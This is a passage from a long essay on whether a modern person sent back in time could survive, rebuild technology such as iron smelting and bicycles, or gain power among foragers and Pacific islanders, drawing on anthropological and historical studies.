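An adult newcomer would be much stronger than a ten-year-old and would probably learn faster, especially if highly intelligent. But children have teachers, and somebody else will feed them when they fail. This comparison suggests that a newcomer should start with fruit and shellfish and leave serious hunting until later.

### A novice's daily budget

*The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies* (Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2021) compiles figures for hunter-gatherers around the world. On average, adults worked 4.5 hours a day for food and brought in 3,061 kilocalories, at an average rate of 729 an hour. The hours include, where possible, time spent making tools, preparing food, and fetching water and firewood, as well as foraging.

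We can use that rate to estimate how long a newcomer would have to work. If s is the newcomer's return rate as a share of the locals' rate, then

hours per day = daily need ÷ (729 × s)

Taking Hagen's estimates of 2,581 kilocalories a day for men and 2,019 for women gives these results:

| Share of the locals' rate | Hours a day for a man | Hours a day for a woman |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 2.8 |
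| 50% | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| 25% | 14.2 | 11.1 |
| 10% | 35.4 | 27.7 |

A man who can work eight hours a day at finding food therefore breaks even at about 44% of the locals' rate. A ten-year-old manages close to the same share of a 20-year-old's rate. At 25% of the locals' rate, he would bring in 1,458 kilocalories in eight hours and fall short by 1,123 a day. If he could safely lose 10 kg of body fat, which stores about 77,000 kilocalories, he would have roughly ten weeks to improve. At 10%, he would have between five and six weeks. He would last somewhat longer if his body used less energy as he lost weight, and not as long in the cold. Hagen's figures are for hunter-gatherers, who tend to be smaller than modern Europeans or Americans and so need less food.

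The right food could change the result completely. In *Energetic Value of Women's Work*, Niclou, Greenwald and Ocobock (2025) had six women from a university campus in Utah pick acorns in an oak grove for an hour at a time. Without an extra load, they gathered about 6,100 kilocalories an hour, enough to feed a man for more than two days. At that rate, he could pick a year's supply in about 153 hours.

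However, this counts only the gathering. The researchers had chosen the place and season and told the women what to do. They also measured the acorns' energy by burning them, which releases more energy than digestion does. Someone who lived on acorns would have to dry and store about 240 kg of them, protect them from mould and mice, then shell and grind about 650 g every day and wash out the bitter tannins. Still, in autumn and near an oak wood, acorns would be a much better plan for a beginner than deer.

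Hunting looks even better in published figures. In *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking*, Ben-Dor and Barkai (2025) calculate average returns of 1,443 kilocalories an hour for wild plants and 16,269 for animals over 100 kg hunted with bows or spears outside rainforests. The hunting average comes from only eight cases, and the true figure could plausibly be between about 5,400 and 27,000. The hunters also had weapons and knew how to use them, and rates of this kind usually leave out the time spent searching for food, which is a large part of a beginner's difficulty.

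An average also doesn't show how long a forager may go without food. Suppose a lone hunter has a one-in-four chance each day of killing enough meat for that day. He would go at least ten days without meat about five times a year. If five hunters with the same odds shared everything, a run that long would almost never happen. Kraft and colleagues argue that the human way of foraging, which uses a lot of energy to get high but unreliable returns, was possible only because people shared food. They note that humans are the only primates who can take a day off. A person alone with a sprained ankle or a fever would have nothing to eat unless they had stored some food.

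Richerson and Boyd (2020) note in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* that people can get no more than about 35% of their energy from protein, because the body can dispose of only so much of the waste. For the man in the table, this is about 900 kilocalories, or roughly the protein in a kilogram of lean meat. He would need the other 1,700 from fat or starch. Small animals have very little fat, so an expert at snaring rabbits could eat as many as he wanted and still starve.

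### Climate, food, predators and disease

The place matters at least as much as the person. Hagen estimates from Kraft and colleagues' data that adult men in different hunter-gatherer societies produce between 1 and 2.4 times the food an average adult needs. A newcomer who produced half as much as a local man would get half of what he needed in the poorest place and 120% in the richest.

The best landing place would be a warm coast with fresh water, shellfish, fruit and nuts. In a mild climate, a newcomer doesn't need good clothing at once and has time to recover from mistakes. A place with long winters or a dry season is much harder, because the newcomer has to find and store extra food while still learning to find enough for one day.

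Wild plants are less dependable than someone used to farm crops might expect. Many foods a modern person would recognise did not exist in their present form before farming. Wild almonds, for example, contain dangerous amounts of cyanide. Tasting a little first would help with plants that are bitter or quickly make people sick, but Richerson and Boyd point out that the cyanide in bitter manioc is harmful at levels too low to taste. The richest foods are also often out of a beginner's reach. According to *The fitness costs and benefits of hunter-gatherer locomotor engagement*, people often have to run after big game, dive for seafood or climb for honey to get the highest returns.

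A newcomer who arrived earlier would find better hunting, because large animals were more plentiful before people helped drive many of them to extinction. A 100-kg antelope could feed one man for about three weeks if he knew how to dry the meat before it spoiled. But there would also have been more big predators, and lions and hyenas steal carcasses from other predators. A group can take turns guarding the meat and watching the fire at night, but a person alone has to leave both unattended while he sleeps.

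In an empty landscape the newcomer would escape diseases that need large populations to persist, such as measles, which dies out in any population smaller than several hundred thousand. The main dangers would be dirty water, parasites, infected wounds and, in some warm regions, malaria. Someone who knows about germs would wash a cut and boil drinking water, if they had something to boil it in. A tetanus vaccination would keep protecting them for years. But a deep wound or a burst appendix that a modern hospital could treat easily would often be fatal.

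Meeting people would give the newcomer teachers, but each side could infect the other. Juana Maria survived 18 years on her island and died, apparently of dysentery, seven weeks after her rescuers brought her to the mainland. A newcomer who arrived with influenza, or who carried dangerous bacteria in the throat without feeling ill, could infect a band that had no resistance to that strain. The Polar Inuit forgot how to make kayaks after an epidemic killed their older members. In a band of thirty, the deaths of two or three elders could destroy much of the knowledge the newcomer needed.

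## How much technology one person could rebuild

Katja Grace asked what a traveller to the year 1200 could introduce, using the bicycle as her example because it is about as simple as modern machines get, but many people cannot draw one. She thought an expert who builds bicycles at home could probably introduce them 600 years early with help from smiths and leatherworkers, but she doubted that anyone would want to ride them. The expert would not have the machines that make bicycle parts or know how those machines work.

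### Drawing a bicycle

In a study published in 2006, the psychologist Rebecca Lawson gave people an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. She counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a real bicycle, such as a frame that joins the two wheels and makes steering impossible. In case people drew badly, she also asked them to pick the correct arrangement from sets of four pictures.

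| Group | People | At least one drawing mistake | At least one wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Keen cyclists | 68 | 9% | 13% |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle in front of them | 58 | 16% | 12% |

The most common mistake in the drawings was to run the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned. Almost all the non-experts had learned to ride. They did much better with a bicycle to look at, which a time-displaced person would not have. The improvement suggests that people don't bother to remember what they can easily look up.

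Grace somewhat overstates how bad people are at this, since nearly half of the first two groups made no mistakes in their drawings. But Lawson's test was also easy. She didn't ask about spokes, chain links or ball bearings, which one of Grace's readers thought a usable bicycle depends on and which most riders never see.

People also overrate how well they understand such things. In a study described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. Their ratings fell after they tried to write step-by-step explanations of four of the items. They overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Lawson's non-experts gave themselves average scores of 4.6 and 4.2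 out of seven before the drawing task, and lowered them by only 0.1 or 0.2 afterwards. A traveller with a list of inventions to introduce would probably discover the gaps in their understanding only after a smith had started work.

A scientist might not do much better outside their own field. Keil (2010), in *Feasibility of Folk Science*, suggests that scientists' explanations may have gaps much like everyone else's. He also suggests that science works because scientists rely on what other people understand, which the traveller can no longer do.

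One of Grace's readers thought the drawing test proved little, because it gave people only a few minutes. He was very confident that he could work out a bicycle in a day or two if he could experiment and piece together everything he knew about them. Another reader found this confidence "wild" and offered him a bet of $500 at even odds. The first reader accepted, promised to avoid pictures of bicycles, and filmed himself and a friend working on the design. They asked to test it with 3D modelling software, because there were real bicycles in the backyard. The sceptic agreed, though he still thought they would probably fail. The two bettors could not tell from the videos whether the design was detailed enough, so they called off the bet.

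The reader was probably right that a few days would help, because anyone who builds even a toy model with a chain around both wheels will soon notice that it cannot steer. The sceptic said he would be most surprised if the reader could build a reasonable bicycle in a month from hardware-store parts. The reader agreed that this was the more interesting question but did not want to spend a month on it. Building a bicycle that way would still have been easier than the traveller's task, because a hardware store sells steel tube, bolts and bearings.

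### Methods that nobody passed on

Grace also asked how a society gets from one set of tools to the next. People in 1200 used the tools of 1200 to make, say, the tools of 1220. They taught their children to use the new tools, and the old ones wore out. Nobody had a reason to remember how to make the new tools from the old. After forty such steps, the people of 2020 have advanced machines and can use them to make more, but hardly anyone knows how to make a lathe without a lathe. On this view, a culture keeps "a best set of instructions for the current situation" and loses much of the rest.

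A reader pointed out that programmers have the same problem. A compiler is a program that turns written code into something a computer can run, and programmers build each new version with an older compiler. Someone who had only the written code for the newest version would have no compiler to build it with.

Other readers replied that modern society includes historians and archaeologists, and that people still know how to smelt bronze. Daniel Kokotajlo thought rediscovery was much easier than discovery. He wrote that knowing something is possible gets a person 90% of the way, and remembering roughly how it looked and worked gets them to 99%. He mentioned the method for making Damascus steel as one that really was lost, but another reader pointed out that researchers now have a good idea how smiths made it. The steel needed certain impurities that the smiths didn't know about, and the craft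 seems to have died out when the mines that supplied the right ore were exhausted.

Iron smelting is a better test of Kokotajlo's percentages. For more than 2,000 years people made iron in a bloomery, a small clay furnace that produces a spongy lump called a bloom. Hamilton (2007), in *Adventures in Experimental Smelting*, writes that some bloomeries survived in North America until the nineteenth century, but that much of the knowledge has since disappeared. When the blacksmith Lee Sauder and his partner Skip Williams tried to revive the method, their first attempt failed dismally. In 2001 another blacksmith, Darrell Markewitz, followed archaeologists' account of a Viking furnace in Newfoundland and failed completely. According to *Standardized Reporting of Experimental Iron Smelting*, most of researchers' early furnaces had also made no useful iron, because a smelt depends on dozens of variables,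 many with fairly tight tolerances.

Sauder, Williams, Markewitz and a fourth smith, Michael McCarthy, eventually learned to make good iron. By 2007 they had run well over 200 smelts between them. Kokotajlo was right that rediscovery is faster, since a few years is far less time than people took to discover smelting. But 99% was far too generous, because these men knew exactly what they were trying to make, had worked with iron for years, and could buy charcoal and plug in an electric blower.

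### A kilogram of iron

Making iron starts with ore. Iron is one of the most common elements, and many bogs and streams contain a rusty ore that needs no mining. Markewitz once collected about 22 litres of it in an hour in Newfoundland, after learning from a specialist what to look for. At home in Ontario he could find hardly any, so he mixed an imitation from potters' pigment and sand. Whoever smelts the ore first roasts it to drive off water, then breaks it into small pieces. Hamilton, who joined a team of five at a smelting workshop, describes pounding about 30 kg of ore into lumps half the size of a pea.

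The fuel takes more work than the ore. Wood burns at 800 to 900 °C at most, and a bloomery needs at least 1,100 °C, so the smelter has to make charcoal. The historian Bret Devereaux (2020) describes the process in *Collections*. A charcoal burner stacks logs tightly around a central shaft, covers the pile with clay and lights it. For six to eight days the burner watches the colour of the smoke, opening and closing holes so that the wood chars without catching fire. Making 1 kg of charcoal typically takes 7 kg of wood. Someone working alone needs eight to ten days to turn about 1,800 kg of wood into 250 kg of charcoal. That includes a day of cutting by a skilled woodcutter, presumably with a metal axe, which the newcomer does not have yet.

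The furnace is small. The archaeologist Peter Crew's *Bryn y Castell, Ffestiniog, Meirionnydd* describes a Welsh hillfort where people made iron in the last centuries BC. Their furnaces were only 20 to 25 cm across inside, with clay walls that had stood more than 50 cm high. Supplying enough air is harder. Markewitz built bellows modelled on Viking pictures and pumped them about once a second, but they gave only a quarter of the air he needed. A person working alone would have to pump for hours while also feeding the furnace.

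Hamilton's team added ore and charcoal every ten minutes for about five hours. Burning charcoal gives off carbon monoxide, which removes oxygen from the ore. The waste rock melts and runs out as slag, while the iron stays solid and collects in a bloom. Several people then hammer the bloom while it is yellow-hot to squeeze out the remaining slag. If the iron absorbs too much carbon, it is too brittle to hammer into shape.

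A smelt at Bryn y Castell produced about 2 kg of bloom, which made only about 0.5 kg of usable iron bar. Crew concluded from experiments reproducing the process that each kilogram of bar took about 100 kg of charcoal and 25 working days. A man eating 2,581 kilocalories a day would eat about 64,500 in that time. Somebody else would have to find this food, which would take about 89 hours of foraging at the average hunter-gatherer's rate of 729 kilocalories an hour.

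An expert could do much better than this. Sauder, quoted on Markewitz's blog Wareham Forge (2009), said he had long used 8 to 10 kg of charcoal for each kilogram of bloom but had recently got this down to 5. His good blooms yielded 60 to 75% of their weight in bar, so he needed about 7 or 8 kg of charcoal for each kilogram of bar. That is less than a tenth of Crew's figure, although it leaves out the fuel for hammering the bloom into a bar. But Sauder had an electric blower, rich ore and ten years' practice. A beginner's figure would probably be closer to Crew's, or worse.

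The next table shows these estimates as days of food for one worker. The weights are rough guesses, and the last column is based on the assumption that an expert needs a fifth of the labour.

| Object | Bar iron | Days of food at Crew's rate | Days of food for an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | 0.1 kg | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Axe head | 1 kg | 25 | 5 |
| 100 spearheads | 30 kg | 750 | 150 |
| Weapons for 500 soldiers | 1,000 kg | 25,000 | 5,000 |

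One determined person with a few weeks' stored food could make a knife or an axe. Arming 500 soldiers would take one worker 68 years at Crew's rate and nearly 14 years at the expert's. Failed smelts would add to these times, since they use almost as much fuel and labour as successful ones. If half the smelts failed, most of the fuel and labour needed would double.

John Plant, an Australian who makes things in the wild without modern tools or materials, has come closest to doing all this alone. He got his ore from bacteria that leave an orange sludge of iron in creeks. By his own account on TheTVDB's *Iron knife made from bacteria* (2022), he spent a month collecting enough for one two-hour smelt. He melted the beads of iron it produced in a clay mould to make a crude knife, his first iron tool after seven years of publishing videos of his projects. He then needed ten hours to sharpen it,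 according to Boing Boing's *Creating a knife using iron bacteria* (2022). He later cast a bar 8 cm long, described in Primitive Technology's *One-Way Blower Iron Smelt & Forging Experiment*, but it crumbled when he tried to forge it, probably because it contained too much carbon. Plant goes home to eat, so he didn't have to find food during the month he spent collecting ore.

### A toaster from raw materials

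In 2009 the British designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make an electric toaster from scratch. He first took apart the cheapest one he could find, which cost less than £4, and counted about 400 parts. He decided to make his own from only five materials: steel, copper, nickel, plastic and mica, a mineral that insulates the heating wires.

Thwaites fetched iron ore for his toaster from an old English mine and smelted it in a homemade furnace, guided by a sixteenth-century book. The metal broke when he hammered it, so he finished smelting it in a microwave oven. He got copper from the water of a disused mine in Wales and chipped mica off a Scottish mountain. He could not get crude oil to make plastic, so he melted plastic waste instead, and he got nickel by melting Canadian coins. After nine months and about £1,200, he plugged the toaster into the mains, and its heating element melted within seconds.

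Thwaites was not an engineer, and an engineer might have built a toaster that worked. But Thwaites could take trains to the mines and ask a professor of metallurgy for advice, which a traveller could not. Even a traveller who built a working toaster would have no electricity to run it.

### What each piece of knowledge needs

Iron and toasters are hard cases. Some of the knowledge a traveller brings is useful immediately, some needs a skilled craftsman, and some is useless without an industrial economy. The table sorts a few examples by what they need and shows who would gain most from each.

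| Knowledge | What it needs | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Handwashing, boiled water | Fuel and a pot | Anyone who copies it |
| Preventing scurvy | Fresh food | Sailors and whoever sends them |
| Better ciphers | People who can write | Whoever keeps the method secret |
| Stirrups | Horses and a leatherworker or smith | Rulers with cavalry |
| Distilling | A coppersmith | Whoever sells the spirits |
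| Printing | Paper, ink, metal type and a press | Whoever owns the press |
| Guns | Saltpetre, metal and skilled founders | Rulers who can pay for them |
| Steam engines | Coal, iron and accurate machine tools | Owners of mines and factories |
| Electronics | Extremely pure materials and many other industries | Nobody within one lifetime |

Which technologies one person could introduce depends on the date. A traveller to ancient Rome could introduce the stirrup, but by 1200 European knights already used stirrups and Italian physicians already distilled alcohol. Some inventions we think of as modern were within reach of much earlier craftsmen. Alessandro Volta's first battery, made in 1800, was a pile of metal discs separated by cloth or card soaked in salt water. A medieval coppersmith could have made something like it, and enough wire for a short telegraph line, if someone had been able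 to explain what was needed.

A steam engine is much harder because its parts have to fit closely. James Watt worked out his main improvement, a separate chamber for condensing the steam, in 1765. Although he lived in the most industrial country in the world, he could not get an accurate enough cylinder for a full-sized engine until about ten years later, when the ironmaster John Wilkinson invented a better machine for boring cannon. Another of Grace's readers gave the example of cheap steel, which needs a Bessemer converter, a vessel that itself takes several tons of expensive, handmade steel to build.

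### Knowledge that gives power over people

A traveller's most useful knowledge is often the worst for gaining power. Clean water and handwashing would save more lives than a better sword, but anybody could copy them after watching once. Any rival with a fire could also copy pasteurisation (heating food or drink to kill germs), so it is hard to see how it could be enough to take over the world, as one of Grace's readers thought it might. The traveller might gain prestige, the status people freely give to someone whose knowledge they value, but only if the neighbours believed that the washing had kept them well.

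Hygiene could give one side an advantage in war, because until the twentieth century disease usually killed more soldiers than the enemy did. A general who kept latrines away from the drinking water would bring more men to battle, and preventing scurvy would let a navy stay at sea longer. In both cases the power would go to someone who already had an army or a fleet, and it would last only until rivals noticed the practice.

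A person with nothing would do much better with a secret that works quickly, such as a good cipher. It needs only pen and ink, and a rival who captures a message can't copy the method just by looking at it. A prince who could write to his allies in secret would have a good reason to keep the traveller alive. The traveller might also earn an income from mathematics, though a reader of Grace's blog warned that mathematicians in 1200 probably had to know a good deal of astrology.

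Inventions that need workshops are more likely to enrich the person who pays for them. Johannes Gutenberg borrowed heavily from the financier Johann Fust to develop his printing press. Fust sued him in 1455, around the time Gutenberg finished his Bible, and took over much of the equipment. Gutenberg was a skilled metalworker in his own country and spoke the language of the court, so a foreigner with the same idea would be even easier to push aside.

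Guns would give the greatest power but require the most help. A traveller to Europe in 1200 would arrive several decades before the first known European recipe for gunpowder, which dates from the 1260s. Europeans then took well over a century to develop cannon that could reliably knock down a castle wall. A traveller who knew what to aim for could shorten this process, but would need a ruler's money for the saltpetre, the metal and the many barrels that would burst. Kokotajlo points out that only the best troops need better weapons, which lowers the cost considerably, but the ruler would still pay it and command the gunners. Making the guns would not in itself put the traveller in charge, just as building Cortés's warships did not make his shipbuilder the ruler of Mexico.

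### Ore, wood, animals and people

A traveller who knows how to make something may still land somewhere that lacks the materials. Bronze needs tin, which is rare, so Bronze Age people often brought it from hundreds of kilometres away. Iron ore is much easier to find, but the fuel to smelt it can run out. Devereaux describes how Roman ironworkers on the island of Elba used up the local wood, after which ships carried the ore to the Italian mainland. Moving the charcoal would have been harder, because it crumbles and becomes worthless after 5 or 6 km. Coal can't simply replace charcoal, because the sulphur in it makes iron brittle. Ironworkers have to bake it into coke first. The Chinese were doing this by the eleventh century, but no European had real success with it until Abraham Darby in 1709. A traveller who remembered coke could make iron with much less wood, but only if there was coal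 nearby.

A lack of suitable animals would also limit what one person could rebuild. In his 1997 book *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large plant-eating mammals that people might have domesticated, of which they had domesticated only 14. Thirteen of those came from Europe, Asia and North Africa, and the other was the ancestor of the llama. A traveller to Mexico in 1200 could describe a plough and a cavalry charge but would find no oxen or horses. Domesticating a new species would take many generations of breeding, and some species have never become tame enough to be useful.

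Population density matters because a workshop needs people who don't have to spend all their time getting food. Suppose a furnace can draw on everyone who lives within 5 km, about as far as charcoal can be transported. At a typical forager density of one person per 10 square kilometres, that area of 79 square kilometres contains eight people, including children. At 30 people per square kilometre, which is plausible for medieval farmland, it contains about 2,400. If the farmers can spare one person in ten, 240 workers could make the iron for those 500 soldiers in about 15 weeks at Crew's rate. This assumes they already have the skills and the local woods can supply 700 tonnes of timber. The eight foragers would need more than eight years even if they all worked full time, which would leave nobody to find food.

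The same limits would slow down a much larger group. Grace had imagined the whole of modern society arriving in 1200, and one reader pointed out that these people would be much poorer without their equipment, so many of the experts would have to farm. Another reader guessed that even a medieval society with a modern education, open trade and no wars would need three to ten generations to reach modern technology, because each generation can build only with the machines and surplus left by the last. A more optimistic reader thought that people who knew what to aim for could make twenty years' progress in a single year. At that rate, the 820 years from 1200 to 2020 would take 41 years. Both figures are guesses, but even the faster one would take a traveller's whole working life, and it assumes that everybody is trying to help.

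### Whether resources or reasoning limit progress

These limits are part of a wider dispute about what holds technology back. In an online debate about the dangers of AI, one sceptic suggested that people overrate reason, and that resources, including labour and energy, might be the limit instead. He thought a burst of invention might come from lucky experiments, and said we later decide that the people who happened to look in the right place were smarter.

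His opponents, much like Yudkowsky, credited human success to intelligence and coordination rather than materials, and noted that a human brain runs on only a few watts. A machine gun contains little metal but can defeat an army that has plenty of it. They added that population had been fairly stable for thousands of years before the industrial revolution, so a larger workforce alone could not explain the change. As a modern example, one of them said that anyone can order a protein by post from a company that makes it to a given DNA sequence, so a would-be inventor lacks only a good enough theory of what proteins do.

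The sceptic answered that sometimes there is not enough information to reason from. A trader may only be able to find out whether a product will sell by buying some and trying to sell it. He added that scientists keep asking for more experiments and better laboratories, and that there is no shortage of bright students. He could not see why the most intelligent people had not already taken over if reasoning were the main limit. His opponent replied that enough reasoning ability would solve most problems with the resources we have now, though it might be far more than any human has. That may be true, but it makes the claim almost impossible to test on humans.

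Predicting the shapes of proteins took both better reasoning and data that thousands of people had spent decades collecting. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most proteins very accurately, which biologists had been trying to do for half a century. It was trained on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment.

The history of invention also has examples of each limit. Watt had the idea for his steam engine years before anyone could bore the cylinder. The materials for a hot-air balloon, however, existed long before the idea. The Montgolfier brothers flew theirs in 1783 using cloth, paper and a fire, all of which people in China had had for well over a thousand years. A lone traveller would do better to look for inventions like the balloon. There are some good ones, but most of what makes a modern country powerful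 is more like Watt's engine.

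## Whether local people would follow, ignore or kill a newcomer

Even a hot-air balloon needs more cloth than one person could easily weave, and several people to hold it down while it fills. A traveller who arrives among strangers therefore needs their help. The strangers might welcome, ignore, enslave or kill the newcomer.

### Prestige and dominance

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, distinguish two kinds of high rank. Dominance is status held by force or the threat of force. Prestige is status that others give freely, and they argue that it grew out of learning. People learn most from the best hunter if he lets them stay close for a long time, so learners flatter experts and defer to them. Henrich later described this deference as a kind of exchange, because learners who show too little respect get less access to the expert.

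A modern person would know many things that nobody else there knew, but they would attract followers only if others recognised their expertise. According to Henrich, people choose whom to learn from by skill and success, by age, sex and ethnicity, and by whom others are watching. A stranger has no record of success, comes from a different ethnic group and has not yet drawn anyone's attention. If all the villagers wait to see whether the others take the stranger seriously, none of them will. But if the stranger impressed one respected person, others would start to pay attention too.

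The skill also has to be one that the locals want. They would soon value someone who could set a broken bone, but a brilliant programmer would have nothing to show them. Learners look for signs that a teacher believes what they teach. A newcomer who wanted the village to boil its water could show this by always boiling their own, but they would need to know the language well to explain the reason.

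Intimidating people takes less talking than persuading them. A large man with a good knife might frighten a household for an evening, but he would be vulnerable once he fell asleep. Unlike a local bully, he would have no brothers to fight beside him or avenge his death.

### Bands that restrain their leaders

Among foragers, even a man with many brothers has trouble giving orders. P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* reprints extracts from a 1993 paper by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Boehm asked why people in communities of a few dozen to a few hundred seem to live as political equals, when both African apes and kingdoms have marked hierarchies. He argued that the followers in these communities dominate their leaders. In a survey of 48 small-scale societies, from hunting bands to settled chiefdoms, he found people controlling would-be rulers by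 criticising, laughing at, disobeying and deserting them and, as a last resort, killing them.

The anthropologist Richard Lee met this ridicule when he lived among the !Kung of the Kalahari in the 1960s. He bought them the biggest ox he could find as a Christmas present, and for days people told him it was a bag of bones and everyone would go hungry. The ox turned out to be thick with fat. A !Kung man explained that they talked this way about every hunter's kill, because a young man who brings in a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as his servants. A traveller who fed a band with a clever trap might be ridiculed too.

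Boehm's examples suggest that local people could also kill a newcomer. A !Kung community might execute "extremely aggressive men", and Aboriginal people in parts of Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, killed men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura of central Australia handed over a man who was "very quarrelsome and strong in magic" to a vengeance party from another people. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief for making his own deals with outsiders, so even a newcomer's host might be in danger. Boehm points out that in a society without feuds, a community can easily kill a man who has no bodyguards. Where clans feud, killing him is riskier because his clan may retaliate. A stranger has no clan, so killing one would be fairly safe in either kind of society.

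The survey's 48 societies were not a random sample, and ethnographers described some of them much more fully than others, so we cannot use the survey to estimate how often would-be rulers were killed. The equality was mostly between adult men. Boehm also had to judge people's intentions. He left out the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed suspected sorcerers, because the anthropologist who studied them did not think they were consciously singling out aggressive people.

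Other anthropologists attributed the equality to circumstances. Nomads cannot pile up wealth, and people who can freely join another band are hard to control. Boehm replied that many egalitarian peoples are neither nomads nor foragers. The two explanations are compatible, and either would make it hard for a newcomer to rule a band.

### What people value in a leader

People who resist bossy leaders may still listen to knowledgeable ones. In *Universal and variable leadership dimensions across human societies* (2020), Garfield, Syme and Hagen recorded which of 109 features were mentioned in each of 1,212 passages about leaders in 59 mostly nonindustrial cultures. The table gives some of their results, with a guess at how a newcomer would compare on the day of arrival.

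| Feature of leaders | Cultures with evidence of it | The newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| High status | 91.5% | Has none |
| Knowledge or intelligence | 81.4% | Has both, but knows little about local matters |
| Resolving conflicts | 78.0% | Does not know the people or their rules |
| Wealth | 66.1% | Has none |
| Favouring relatives for advantage | 64.4% | Has no relatives |
| Representing the group | 64.4% | Could speak for it only to other foreigners |
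| Generosity | 61.0% | Has nothing to give away |
| Coercive authority | 59% | Has none |

This is good evidence that people in very different societies see their leaders as knowledgeable or clever. However, Garfield and colleagues recorded knowledge and intelligence as a single trait, so their results cannot show which one mattered. They also counted a culture towards the percentage even if only one passage mentioned the trait.

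The passages describe people who were already leaders and leave out clever people whom nobody followed, so they don't show how likely a clever person is to lead. Suppose that each community of 100 adults has ten very clever members and one leader, and that in four out of five communities the leader is one of the ten. Each clever person then has an 8% chance of leading, compared with about 0.2% for each of the others. Clever people are 36 times as likely to lead, but 92% of them still lead nobody.

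Hunter-gatherers stood out in the survey because ethnographers often wrote that their leaders could not coerce anyone, which fits Boehm's account. Humility was the trait that best predicted such reports. A newcomer who announced that he was a master intelligence, as Twain's hero does, would hurt his chances of being accepted.

Shamans, who claim to deal with spirits, do not fit neatly into either of Henrich and Gil-White's two kinds of rank. About 8% of the passages mentioned shamans or leaders with supernatural powers. These people gained their position through special knowledge, as experts do, but others also feared them. In the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, a chief punished offenders by telling his sorcerers to kill them by magic. Garfield and colleagues conclude that leaders can use knowledge to help or harm people. Someone whose knowledge nobody could explain might well end up in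 the same position, and could either gain power or meet the same fate as the Iliaura magician.

*The Multi-Capital Leadership Theory* (Garfield, von Rueden and Hagen, 2025) divides a leader's resources into four kinds. Material capital is wealth, social capital is contacts and standing, somatic capital is physical qualities such as height and health, and neural capital is knowledge and mental ability. A modern traveller might be taller and healthier than the locals but would have no wealth or contacts. They would also have less neural capital than they seem to, because it includes knowledge of the local rules of kinship and ritual, which even local teenagers would know better.

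### Castaways and their chiefs

From the 1780s to the 1850s, hundreds of foreigners, most of them shipwrecked sailors, deserters or escaped convicts, lived ashore among Pacific islanders. They are an unusually good test case because they knew about iron, guns and long-distance trade but arrived alone or in small groups. The historian H. E. Maude wrote the standard study of these beachcombers. According to a review in The Spectator (1969), he concluded that they considerably affected the politics and economies of several islands by introducing European-style tools, weapons and ideas of barter.

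*The Role of the Beachcombers in the Caroline Islands* (Hezel, 1978) follows up Maude's work in a group of islands north of New Guinea. In Palau, two paramount chiefs, the Ibedul and the Reklai, led rival alliances, and any foreigner who settled there became the "property" of one or the other. When the sailor Madan Blanchard chose to stay behind in 1783, the Ibedul gave him wives, land and the rank of a chief, and put him in charge of the muskets. Later beachcombers had the job of persuading the crews of visiting warships that their chief's enemies were dangerous rebels. The Reklai held two shipwrecked Americans for a ransom of 200 muskets and several kegs of powder. The Ibedul killed the trader Andrew Cheyne, who had tried to profit from both sides.

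These men did very little to modernise Palau. The islanders already had some European iron adzes in 1788, and by 1875 they had steel ones and not much else. At most ten foreigners stayed longer than a year or two in that time, so the sample is small, but it suggests that living beside someone who has seen an industrial country is not enough to start an industrial revolution.

Two other islands, Kusaie and Ponape (now Kosrae and Pohnpei), show how local politics could decide whether foreigners lived or died. About 30 foreigners lived on each in the mid-1830s. Kusaie had one paramount chief. Its people had attacked several ships, and a captain who stayed for nine weeks in early 1843 found no foreigners left. He presumed that the islanders had killed them all to keep the attacks secret. Ponape had five rival chiefs. In 1835, angry that some castaways would not hand over their boat, the chiefs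 nearly decided to kill every foreigner. The plan collapsed when the spokesman for one powerful chief declared that he would protect those in his territory. By about 1850, Ponape had roughly 150 foreign residents.

With only two islands to compare, we can't be sure that the number of chiefs made the difference, and no eyewitness left a record of the killings on Kusaie. But rivalry between chiefs could plausibly protect a newcomer, because someone whom one chief wants dead may be useful to that chief's enemy.

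Beachcombers were also less useful once the islanders could manage without them. On Ponape they controlled the trade with whaling ships for years, setting the price of yams and paying the chiefs in muskets, axes and tobacco. Missionaries then taught the islanders to trade for themselves, and by about 1870 the foreign middlemen had gone. On Kusaie, many people spoke English by 1844 and the chief dealt with captains himself, so foreigners who settled there after the killings had little to do.

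A time-displaced person would have a weaker position than most beachcombers, because no ships from the modern world would arrive. They could not act as an interpreter or broker, and nobody would bring them more gunpowder. But no rival with the same knowledge would turn up.

Some of these foreigners were Pacific islanders rather than Europeans. *Secret Sharers* (Chappell, 1994) describes islanders who settled on islands other than their own and served ambitious chiefs there. One was Hitihiti, a young man from Bora Bora who had sailed with Captain Cook. He knew how to use firearms, and he became a war leader for Pomare I of Tahiti.

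### Ten lone outsiders

The people in the next table arrived in different centuries and met very different societies. The third column includes goods the locals took from them, because those goods were often a reason to keep the newcomer.

| Outsider | Useful knowledge | What arrived with them | Protector | Highest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalo Guerrero, Yucatán, 1511 | Soldiering | Almost nothing | The Maya lord of Chetumal | War captain |
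| Jerónimo de Aguilar, Yucatán, 1511 | Reading, religion | A prayer book | Another Maya lord | Trusted slave |
| Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, Texas, 1528 | Prayers, a little surgery | Almost nothing | One community after another | Healer with a large following |
| William Adams, Japan, 1600 | Navigation, shipbuilding, mathematics | A ship with cannon | Tokugawa Ieyasu | Adviser with an estate |
| John Young, Hawaii, 1790 | Seamanship, gunnery | A captured schooner and cannon | Kamehameha | Governor of an island |
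| Isaac Davis, Hawaii, 1790 | Seamanship, gunnery | The same schooner and cannon | Kamehameha | Adviser with land |
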